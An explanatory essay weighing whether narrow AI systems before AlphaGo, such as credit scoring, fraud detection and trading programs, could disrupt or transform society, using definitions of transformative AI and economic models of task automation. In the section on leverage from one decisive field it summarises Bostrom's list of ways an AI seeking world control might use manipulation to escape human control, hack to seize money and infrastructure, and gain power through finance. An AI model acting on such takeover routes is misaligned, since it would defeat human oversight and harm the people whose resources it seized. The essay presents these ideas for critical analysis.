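# Narrow AI in finance, genetics and chemistry before AlphaGo, and whether it transformed society

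## What narrow AI, disruption and transformation mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is built to do one task or a small family of tasks and cannot apply its skill to others. General intelligence is the ability to perform well across most tasks that people can do, including new ones. AI became front-page news in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. By then, narrow systems had been approving loans, trading shares, assembling genomes, choosing breeding bulls and running chemical plants for years, mostly with little public notice.

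Some writers conclude from that record that a system with a single skill can disrupt the world without general intelligence. Others hold that society changes only when a technology works across most of what people do. They disagree partly about facts concerning banks, laboratories and national economies, but much of the disagreement seems to arise because people use "narrow", "disrupt" and "transform" in several senses and often switch between them.

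A credit score is a convenient example of a narrow system. The European Commission, in draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, separates creditworthiness (a person's ability and willingness to pay) from the credit score, a number that represents it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. To produce the number, a lender starts with records of past borrowers: income, missed payments, length of employment, and whether each person repaid. One common method, logistic regression, finds a weight for each of these facts, adds the weighted facts into a single sum z, and converts the sum into a probability of default:

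p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, an applicant whose sum comes to −2 has a default probability of about 12%. If a missed payment adds 1 to the sum, the probability rises to about 27%. The lender picks a cut-off probability and refuses everyone above it.

The program can do nothing else. It cannot detect a forged payslip or value the house that secures the loan. To do either, a lender has to collect different data and build a different system.

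Far more impressive programs are also narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated between 100 and 200 million positions per second. But Shadbolt (2022) notes in *From So Simple a Beginning* that transferring its ability to any other task proved much harder. IBM's Watson seemed broader because it won a television general-knowledge quiz in 2011. IBM then tried to turn it into a physician, but according to Shadbolt, the company ended up with assistants for routine medical tasks because a doctor's work involves many changes of task and context.

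### AlphaGo as a dividing line

Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, far too many for a computer to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo avoided searching them all by combining a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights. A "policy network" picks out promising moves, and a "value network" estimates who will win from a given position. According to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's history of the program, AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between expert players and then improved by playing against versions of itself.

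In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues presented this as the first time a computer had beaten a professional on the full-sized board, a feat that people had expected to take at least another decade. Just before AlphaGo's next match, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* pointed out that Fan Hui had won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. AlphaGo won that next match, against Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind, more than 200 million people watched.

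Brundage thought AlphaGo was an impressive leap, but less sudden than it appeared in the headlines. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. On the smallest hardware DeepMind tested, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs, and possibly no stronger than the newest of them. He also doubted the claim that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early. In 2011, one forecaster had extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by about a year.

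March 2016 was arguably a landmark in public attention more than a technical beginning. Deep neural networks were already in everyday use for image recognition, speech recognition and search ranking, as Google noted in its post after the match. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) makes a stronger claim for the match, that the victory heralded the modern era of AI, and traces several later scientific systems back to it. Hassabis leads the company that built AlphaGo, so his claim deserves some caution, although later programs do descend from AlphaGo. The date is also useful because systems already running before the match did not result from the excitement that followed it. They can therefore be used to test what narrow AI could do when few people outside the trades concerned were watching.

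AlphaGo was narrow AI because it played only Go. Google acknowledged in the same post that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

### What counts as AI

Many of the systems in use before 2016 ran on regression, search or hand-written rules. The statisticians, breeders and process engineers who built them often did not call them AI. If these systems were not AI, their effects can't be evidence of what AI did.

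Regulators have had to decide what counts as AI, and their attempt shows how hard that is. The EU's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply that test to familiar methods. They include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. They also include expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, because these systems reason from encoded knowledge to new cases. They exclude chess programs that search ahead and judge positions by fixed rules, which on a plain reading would rule out Deep Blue. They also exclude linear and logistic regression, at least where these serve as established optimisation methods, on the ground that they do not go beyond "basic data processing".

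Under the guidelines, one sign of such basic processing is that people have used the system in an established way for many years. This criterion is awkward for anyone studying the decades before AlphaGo, because it would exclude methods for having succeeded early.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, objected to the same wording when the Commission released the guidelines in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that how long a method has been in use should be irrelevant, and that the exclusion covers regression only where it speeds up some other calculation. On this reading, regression that helps to decide whether a person receives a benefit or a service remains AI under the Act. The question has practical consequences because the Commission's later draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat credit-scoring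 models in consumer lending and mortgages as high-risk AI, according to the law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. Two lenders could refuse the same applicant on the same data, one using a neural network and the other a regression, and if regression were excluded, only the first would have used AI.

ICCL seems to have the better argument, at least for judging effects, because a refused applicant is no better off if the arithmetic is old. This report therefore counts a method as narrow AI, whatever its technique, if it takes over a judgement that trained people used to make or makes one that no person could make at that scale. The first condition is close to the European Commission's description of automated decisions, which replace processes "traditionally handled by human judgement". A credit score meets it because loan officers used to assess applicants themselves.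 A program that assembles a genome from millions of DNA fragments meets the second, since nobody could do that by eye. A spreadsheet that adds up monthly sales meets neither.

This rule counts plain statistics as narrow AI, which makes the record of narrow AI longer and more impressive than a stricter definition would. It therefore favours the claim in dispute, that a machine with one skill can change an industry. A reader who thinks that only systems with a substantial capacity to learn deserve the name could fairly regard much of what follows as the history of computing and statistics, and would need to know which method lay behind each success. But a regression that displaces loan officers is relevant to the claim whatever its builders called it.

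### Three things that can be broad

People who call AI "narrow" or "general" may be describing the system, the technique behind it, or its effects on the world. A system is broad if the same trained program handles many tasks. A technique is broad if engineers can use it to build many different systems, even if each does only one thing. Effects are broad if they reach many parts of life, whatever produced them.

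Narrow systems are often built with techniques that have wider uses. AlphaGo was a narrow system, but DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, as Hassabis recounts, and the company went on to apply related methods in science and mathematics. Even so, he describes its scientific models as "highly specialized". Before the Lee match, Brundage wrote that progress so far had produced "general approaches for building narrow systems", and that this did not imply much progress towards general approaches for building general ones. The direct effects of AlphaGo's play were mostly on people who play Go.

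Two months after the match, Holden Karnofsky drew a related distinction in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He separated intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that carry them out. Each function might need its own specialised algorithm, in which case AI would advance one function at a time. Or a few algorithms, slightly modified, might perform a great many functions. He thought the evidence from AI research and neuroscience was compatible with either view, though recent progress in deep learning had given the second more support.

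Machine learning has spread through every sector of the economy, but that does not show that narrow AI has had broad effects. The spread may consist of thousands of separate programs, built by separate teams for separate jobs, and none of them need have changed much on its own. People disagree about whether the combined effects of these programs should be attributed to narrow AI or to a broad technique. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) suggests that AI may be better understood as a method that leads to a cluster of technologies than as a single technology. On that view, credit scoring is one member of a large family, and its effects can be assessed separately from the family's.

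### How much change is enough

Disruption here means a lasting change in how an industry works, who does its work and which firms profit. This is a modest standard, because an industry can be disrupted while most people outside it notice only a different price or a quicker answer.

Transformative AI is a far more demanding idea. Karnofsky gave two definitions in his post of May 2016. The first is rough and conceptual: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy by meeting any one of three conditions:

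- AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- Some technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

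Neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition about jobs, for instance, depends on what systems can do, and employers might be slow to use them. Karnofsky thought that anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

The three conditions also differ in how broad a system's skills must be. A system with one skill cannot do most of the world's jobs, so it cannot meet the condition about wages. The condition about scientists requires considerable breadth within research, though it could be met in a single field. The condition about surveillance and weapons sets no minimum number of skills. Karnofsky deliberately left room for narrow systems, allowing that transformative effects might come from "a relatively small number of domains".

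Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They tended to underestimate the size of the change it described, partly because of widespread talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. It is also much larger than the changes from the second and third industrial revolutions, which brought electrification and computers. By this standard, even a technology that reorganised every bank in the world would fall well short of being transformative.

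That leaves a wide gap between disrupting an industry and remaking civilisation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone fill it with three levels.

| Level | What has to change | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain or sector, in a practically irreversible way | Nuclear weapons and their effect on warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, in a practically irreversible way; a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
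| Radically transformative | As above, and so extreme that long-run measures of progress and well-being shift sharply | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top level of this scale. The middle level, although it is called "transformative", is considerably weaker. From here on, "transformative AI" has Karnofsky's meaning unless the text specifies the weaker one. The middle level also relates to the economics of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are widely used, keep improving and prompt further inventions in many sectors.

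All three levels require practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change even if it had the will, knowledge and resources to try. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe two ways this can happen. People may build their lives around a technology until they depend on it. Removing electricity now, for example, would probably cause catastrophic loss of life because hospitals and trade could not function. A technology may also change incentives permanently, as nuclear weapons did for any state considering war with another great power.

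Irreversibility is necessary but not sufficient for a technology to pass the test. One example of lock-in given by the test's creators is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is very unlikely to change, but hardly anyone would say that it transformed society. Someone still has to judge whether the domain is important enough. The scale also treats the breadth of a change and its extremity as rising together, a simplification that its creators adopt for practical reasons. Nuclear weapons fit this simplification poorly, since they are on the bottom level although they could end most of what the upper levels measure. Finally, the definitions are about a technology's *potential* to cause change, which suits forecasting, but systems that have been running for decades should be judged by whether the change took place.

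Credit scoring can illustrate each level. If automated scoring took over consumer lending in some country, most loan officers lost their old role, and the lenders with the best data took the profits, that would be disruption. It would be narrowly transformative only if the country could not go back, perhaps because lending at the new volume had become impossible without scores and too many households relied on it. A determined government could still ban the scores and accept slower and scarcer credit, so the classification would depend on how bad the consequences of going back must be to count as prohibitive. To match electricity, the effects would have to spread well beyond lending and raise productivity across the economy. They would have to show up on Muehlhauser's charts to reach the level of the industrial revolution.

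Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether narrow AI had transformed society, because "transformed" can mean different things, and each meaning requires different evidence. The records of a single industry can establish disruption and, with some argument about reversibility, support a claim of narrow transformation. A claim of transformation on the scale of electricity requires figures for whole economies. At the highest level of transformation, no single technology offers a clear precedent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that even the steam engine produced the industrial revolution by itself.

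## The case that a single-task system can be enough

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" imply that we should be concerned mostly with human-like or very general systems. Several writers think narrow systems deserve much of that concern too, for different reasons. Economies may already depend on narrow systems. A system that dominates one decisive field might use what it gains there to get power elsewhere. A narrow system might speed up a very important science, or do great harm because people put it in charge of something important. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and they don't all support the same amount of change.

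### Dependence

In a 2002 reply to the technology business magazine *Red Herring*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the economy already depended on narrow AI. His examples included software for detecting credit-card fraud, trading on patterns in market data and helping to discover drugs.

The argument is partly convincing because businesses expand to suit the tools they have. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank handles 10 million card payments a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check one. A clerk working eight hours could check 960 payments, so the bank would need more than 10,000 clerks to replace its fraud software. It probably took on that many payments only because it had software to check them. This resembles the lock-in through dependence that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe.

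But a bank that lost its fraud software would probably check only the largest payments, write off more losses and raise its fees, rather than hire 10,000 clerks. Some shoppers would go back to cash. This would be expensive and annoying, but much less serious than a hospital losing its electricity.

Kurzweil was also describing many systems. If they all stopped on the same day, it might well be a catastrophe, but few people outside its industry would notice the loss of any one system. His examples are therefore much stronger evidence that narrow AI matters a great deal in total than that one system with one skill can be enough.

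### Leverage from one decisive field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a summary and discussion thread from an online reading group that was working through the book, pairs each superpower with the use that an AI might make of it if it were trying to take control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent.
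- Strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opponents.
- Social manipulation, to win support and escape human control.
- Hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure.
- Technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, to earn money that pays for everything else.

Bostrom says an AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. At that level, an AI can use one skill to make up for others it lacks. For instance, an AI that was superb at AI research could build itself social skills, and one that was superb at making money could hire people who had them.

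Bostrom also thought that an agent might need surprisingly few skills to take over much of the accessible universe in the long run, provided it was patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed. According to the reading group's summary, strength in only a few narrow areas could be enough. This is probably the most ambitious claim anyone makes for narrow ability, but it depends heavily on the absence of opponents, and most real disputes over power involve them.

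The superpowers may also not be very narrow. Strategizing draws on politics, logistics and psychology, and economic productivity, in its ordinary sense, covers most paid work. Hacking is perhaps the closest to a single skill, but it also requires judging which targets are valuable.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence leads to power over others. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis wondered whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but have not taken control of them.

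One participant in the thread saw tremendous risk in an AI that could "beat the world in narrow fields, like finances or war". Such a program would be working inside a hedge fund or a national military, which society already accepts, and people might recognise the danger too late to stop it, even if they could hope to outwit a program that only traded shares or planned battles. When another participant asked why a financial AI would be so threatening, the reply was that it might gather trillions of dollars, where today's hedge funds gain billions. Its owners would still be far from ruling the world, but they could spend the money in dangerous ways, including on research into more general AI.

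Someone else in the thread thought the plan would fail much earlier, because governments would permanently close the stock markets and make people buy shares in person, with a signature on paper, before they let a single trader become so dominant. Another participant worried more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate of self-driving cars, trains, boats and planes, because it would know how to act on the physical world.

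The prediction about closing the markets seems broadly right, because a trader's gains are entries in records that exchanges, banks and courts maintain, and those institutions can stop honouring them. They would also have time to act, since even a fund that began with $1 billion and doubled its money every year would need ten years to reach $1 trillion. During those years, rivals could copy the fund's methods, and its own orders would grow large enough to move prices against it. One defender of the scenario conceded that it depends on a single AI being much better than all its competitors.

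War is harder to dismiss, because a losing army cannot call off the fighting. But a program that plans wars better than any human military staff might not count as narrow.

Even if the financial scenario worked, the trading program would supply only the money. Its owners, or a more general AI that they paid for, would have to use that money to transform the world, so the narrow system would not have transformed it alone.

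### Persuasion

Daniel Kokotajlo, then writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considered persuasion as a different kind of leverage in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). Political campaigns already test which messages work on which voters, and recommendation algorithms choose much of the news people see. Kokotajlo expected better versions of both, along with chatbots that persuade people directly and "coaches" that analyze a target's past conversations and suggest what the user should say next. He argued that such tools could improve a great deal before anyone built a general intelligence.

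Small improvements could matter because ideas spread by copying. Kokotajlo considered a 10% higher rate of replication a big deal. If an idea starts level with its rival and gains 10% on it in every round of sharing, it will be about 2.6 times as common after ten rounds and 6.7 times after twenty. Real audiences get bored and rivals respond, so the advantage would not compound so neatly, but the arithmetic shows why he didn't think a tool had to be irresistible to matter.

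He speculated that political and religious movements would use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Large movements would have more money and data, and so better tools, which would likely leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. People would then be worse at noticing and solving shared problems, and the risk of war might rise. As possible precedents, he mentioned suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century.

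Kokotajlo hedged all this heavily. He expected progress to be slow, defences to improve and public reasoning to get worse, though not massively. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

A good persuader has to understand language, the subject under discussion and the person listening, so persuasion is not a single skill even when a list presents it as one. Kokotajlo expected much of the improvement in persuasion to come from language models, and the AI persuaders that researchers have since measured are mostly general-purpose models. The recommendation feed is a better example of a narrow system, because it only ranks items yet influences what a very large number of people read.

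### Why the effects might not show up in GDP

Economic growth may be a late sign that narrow AI is changing the world. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also from 2020, Kokotajlo argued that the most important change could come before the effect on growth. Forecasters often define transformative AI by its effect on gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Kokotajlo thought they should care instead about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

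He reasoned that one set of AI abilities would speed up growth after some delay, and another set would bring about the point of no return after a delay of its own. Growth is a good guide to the point of no return only if the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He saw no reason to assume either, and several reasons why the point of no return might come earlier:

- An AI that cost $1 million a day to run might still be worth the price to a political faction, whereas an AI that replaced ordinary workers would have to be cheaper than they are.
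- Growth requires new products, new factories and victories over established firms, all of which take years. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up the economy. Kokotajlo believed that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth.

He used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone relying on faster growth as the sign of a change in who ruled the world would have noticed it about 150 years late.

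This is a good argument against treating GDP as the only measure, but a weaker one for the power of single-task systems, which was not its main purpose. The Europeans had ships, guns, horses, local allies and diseases to which the people of the Americas had little resistance, so the conquests hardly show what one technology can do by itself. Kokotajlo also warned against relying heavily on the analogy.

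One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should accelerate somewhat first. He replied that faster growth might require machines to take over an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then they could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. That may be so, but it makes the difficulty plainer, because machines that can do nearly a third of what people do are, taken together, very broad.

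Flat growth figures do not prove that narrow AI has changed nothing important, but anyone who sets them aside needs other evidence of an important change. Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI projects would be a considerably better indicator than world output, though share prices also reflect investors' hopes.

### Discovery

A narrow system might change the world through something it helped people invent. Karnofsky observed that new technologies and ideas seem to have driven the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If so, an AI that greatly accelerated the right science or engineering, "in one field or many", might set off a comparable change. One of his examples was a system that speeds up particular, highly important areas of science but is limited in others.

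In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He said it was important to this view that there were many possible paths to it, some of which did not require machines to reproduce most functions of a human brain.

Discovery has an advantage over the other routes because a result can remain useful after the search that produced it ends. A program that finds a better catalyst doesn't have to build the factory or sell the product. Once chemists know the recipe, they can use it indefinitely, even if nobody runs the program again. An extremely narrow system can therefore have extremely broad effects, which is what the case for narrow AI requires.

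The effect of a single-task program depends largely on whether it speeds up the step that most limits progress. Suppose that a new drug takes twelve years to develop and that chemists spend two of them looking for a suitable molecule. A program that found the molecule instantly would shorten the whole process by only a sixth. If the search took decades and everything else was quick, the same program would change the field. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an obvious test of this.

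Some of Karnofsky's other examples are not very narrow. He imagined systems that analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them. A system that could do all three would be doing much of a scientist's job. He was also describing what future systems might do, so his argument shows only a possibility, and we can't tell from it whether any system built before AlphaGo came close.

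### Damage

The last argument applies even to systems with almost no intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat–Yet* (Marcus, 2014), an essay for The Wall Street Journal, discussed recent warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI might threaten humanity. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who also ran an AI company, thought superintelligent machines were unlikely to arrive soon. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) reports his view that computers could balance a chequebook or land an aeroplane but lacked a teenager's ability to learn a new video game.

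Marcus was more concerned about the control that people were already handing to automated systems. In April 2015, the website OODA Loop reposted, without a byline, a passage that is almost certainly from his essay. According to the passage, "a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage" if people give it enough power. Small bugs had already caused stock-market flash crashes that cost hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes, and in future driverless cars, a bug similar to one that merely deletes a grocery list could kill somebody.

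Marcus suggested more research on program verification (proving mathematically that software does what its designers intend) and laws on the use of automation in particular risky applications. An AI researcher who had worked in the field since 1958 circulated a summary of the essay. The researcher had yet to see anything in AI to be frightened of, "except trusting it to work".

The argument is sound as far as it goes. How much harm a program can do depends on what its owners have connected it to, not on how clever it is. But then the argument is not really about AI, since a faulty valve or a mistaken spreadsheet entry can also do great damage if enough depends on it. The harm is also often reversible, because the operators can switch the system off, cancel some of the trades and repair the bug. An expensive accident would lead to a lasting change in society only if it became a catastrophe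 too large to recover from, or if an institution were too dependent on the system to switch it off. Such a catastrophe would require people to have connected the software to something like a nuclear arsenal.

### Two single-purpose technologies

Nuclear weapons and synthetic fertiliser are the best evidence that a technology with one function can have enormous effects. They also make it easier to see what the software examples lack.

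A nuclear weapon does nothing but explode. It was decisive because no state had a reliable defence against it and no amount of ordinary skill could make up for not having the weapon. It also works as a threat, without being used. A government can refuse to recognise a trading program's profits, but it has no such power over the effects of a nuclear explosion.

Nuclear weapons also proved hard to control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, rejected the plan, and a participant in *Superintelligence 8* thought it did so because it expected to be outvoted in the agency. Another participant thought powerful AI would be even harder to control, because a nuclear programme needs huge, conspicuous facilities, while a government could hide AI researchers in a basement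 and run their programs in server farms it already owned. The participant wrote this in 2014, before the largest AI projects needed data centres that are difficult to hide. Software is also easier to copy than a bomb, so it is harder to ban and a lead in it is harder to keep.

The Haber-Bosch process is the better comparison for peaceful uses. Plants need nitrogen, and air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that most plants cannot use. Before the twentieth century, farmers relied on manure, on crops such as beans whose root bacteria capture nitrogen, and on imported deposits of guano and nitrate. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make nitrogen from the air react with hydrogen at high pressure and temperature over a catalyst, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process:

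N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The product is ammonia, which factories use to make fertiliser. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that nitrogen fertiliser was feeding about 48% of the world's population by 2008, or roughly 3.2 billion people. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have adapted without the process, for example by growing more beans or eating less meat. Even a much lower estimate would mean that more than a billion people rely on one chemical reaction.

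Ammonia synthesis had this effect because nitrogen was a weak link, an input that limited the harvest however much of everything else a farmer had. Farmers also needed water, other nutrients and, later, crop varieties that could use so much fertiliser, and the full effect took decades. Still, society depends on synthetic ammonia far more strongly than on anything in Kurzweil's examples, because if the supply stopped, no increase in fees or staff could replace it and many people would starve.

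Fraud detection lowers a cost that banks could otherwise pass on to customers, rather than relieving a shortage of this kind. A trading program competes largely for profits that would have gone to other traders, and its owner needs the rest of the financial system to keep honouring the results. A recommendation feed has a somewhat stronger claim because it can change incentives, as nuclear weapons did. Once one political movement gains from it, the others can hardly ignore it. The comparison is limited, though, because people can ignore a message but not a bomb.

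Drug discovery comes closest to ammonia synthesis, since a single good molecule can treat millions of people for as long as factories make it. But a promising molecule must first go through years of clinical trials, and most candidates fail, whereas farmers could increase their yields as soon as they added nitrogen.

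## The case that breadth is what matters

Synthetic ammonia is unusual, because most of the technologies that economic historians credit with remaking whole economies had many uses. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of these general-purpose technologies in *General purpose technologies "Engines of growth"?* (1995), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as leading examples.

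Electric motors show why it matters that these technologies prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the owner had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The motors saved some energy, but much of the gain came from new factories designed around them. Those factories also created demand for better motors, and better motors made more uses worthwhile.

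Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave a reason why this might go slowly. A motor manufacturer doesn't receive all the profit from a redesigned factory, and a factory owner who finds a new use for motors doesn't receive what other users gain when manufacturers respond with better ones. Both therefore invest less than would be best for everyone, and each has some reason to wait for the other.

A single-task system is at a disadvantage by this standard. Lenders may invent new kinds of loan around a better credit score, but a shipyard can't invent anything with it and gains only if borrowing gets easier. Machine learning as a technique is a much better candidate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), describes AI as in some sense simply the latest general-purpose technology, after electricity, semiconductors and the internet. His claim is about AI systems as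 a whole, and it could be true even if no single system had much effect by itself.

### Leading sectors and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied the idea to great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries pulled ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies, which took decades and depended more on a large supply of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. He rejects an older view, that a country pulls ahead by dominating a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals, and taking the profits while its lead lasts.

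In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. A century later, Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan still didn't overtake the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. Ding thinks this was because computers spread more slowly through the rest of the Japanese economy.

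Synthetic dyes were disruptive. German synthetic indigo destroyed most of India's indigo trade within about two decades, but it did not transform the German economy, let alone the world's.

Ding studied only a few cases, and he asked which country came out ahead, not how much life changed. The same German chemical industry also produced the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and national rankings don't measure how many people that ammonia feeds. His contrast is therefore better evidence about economic leadership than about the limits of what one sector can do.

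### What one task is worth

There is a simple way to estimate how much an economy gains when a single task gets cheaper. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in an efficient and competitive economy, a small productivity improvement in one industry raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the improvement times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For a task, the corresponding weight is its cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it:

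gain in output ≈ cost share × fraction of the cost saved

Suppose a task takes 5% of all spending and a machine halves its cost. The saving frees 2.5% of the economy's resources. If the prices of those resources already roughly matched their worth, people can use them to produce about 2.5% more of other things.

Estimates of this kind are only as reliable as the figures that go into them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, mention two forecasts for AI as a whole over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

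The rule also applies to tasks within an industry, which explains a good deal of the disagreement about narrow AI. If, to use invented figures, assessing applicants makes up 5% of a lender's costs and lending makes up 2% of the economy, then assessment makes up 0.1% of the economy. A program that made assessment free could eliminate the jobs of thousands of loan officers and shift business to the banks with the best data, yet the direct gain in national output would be too small to notice in the statistics.

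### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so we can't use it to predict what happens when a machine becomes thousands of times better than a person at a task. That depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, every task is necessary. A mortgage lender with instant credit scores still has to value the house, check the documents and collect the payments, and no number of extra scores will make up for a missing valuation.

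In the usual model of such an economy, there is a ceiling on what any single task can contribute. Let s be the task's cost share, and let its productivity become infinite. If the workers and machines in the other tasks stay as they were, output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the workers and machines that used to do the task move to the remaining ones, the factor is

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

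For a task with a 5% share and σ = 0.5, the first exponent is −1 and the second is −2. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5%, if the freed inputs are not reallocated, and by a factor of 1/0.95², or about 11%, if they move to the remaining tasks. The second figure is larger because the freed inputs were 5% of the total, so reallocating them gives each remaining task 1/0.95 times as much labour and equipment as before.

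Other values show how much depends on the assumptions:

| Cost share made free | σ | Gain if other inputs stay fixed | Gain if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 17% | 23% |
| One third | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| One third | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

Two of these cases come from Jones and Tonetti, who hold other inputs fixed. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite productivity in everything software now does would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They also consider mental work that a person could do remotely at a computer, which they assume accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise output by just under a fifth, or by about 78% if the displaced workers are equally useful elsewhere. The actual gain would probably be somewhere in between, since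 a redundant analyst can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time.

The ceiling also means that when a task improves quickly, later improvements to it are worth less. Take the 5% task again, with σ = 0.5 and inputs free to move. If its cost falls a hundredfold, output rises by nearly 10%, and the task's share of spending shrinks to about 0.5%. A second hundredfold fall might be just as impressive technically, but it adds only about 1%.

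Something like this seems to have happened to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But according to Jones and Tonetti, information technology's share of US business income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. We should expect this if σ is below one. They also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ between tasks must be lower still.

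Tasks in a real job come in sequence, though the weak-link model treats them as separate. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the steps people hand to AI tend to occur in unbroken chains, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered through the job. People are also more likely to give AI a step if it already does the one next to it. A plausible reason is that each handover takes time, because someone has to prepare the input and check the result. A system with one skill needs a handover before and after the step it does.

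### What automation did after 1950

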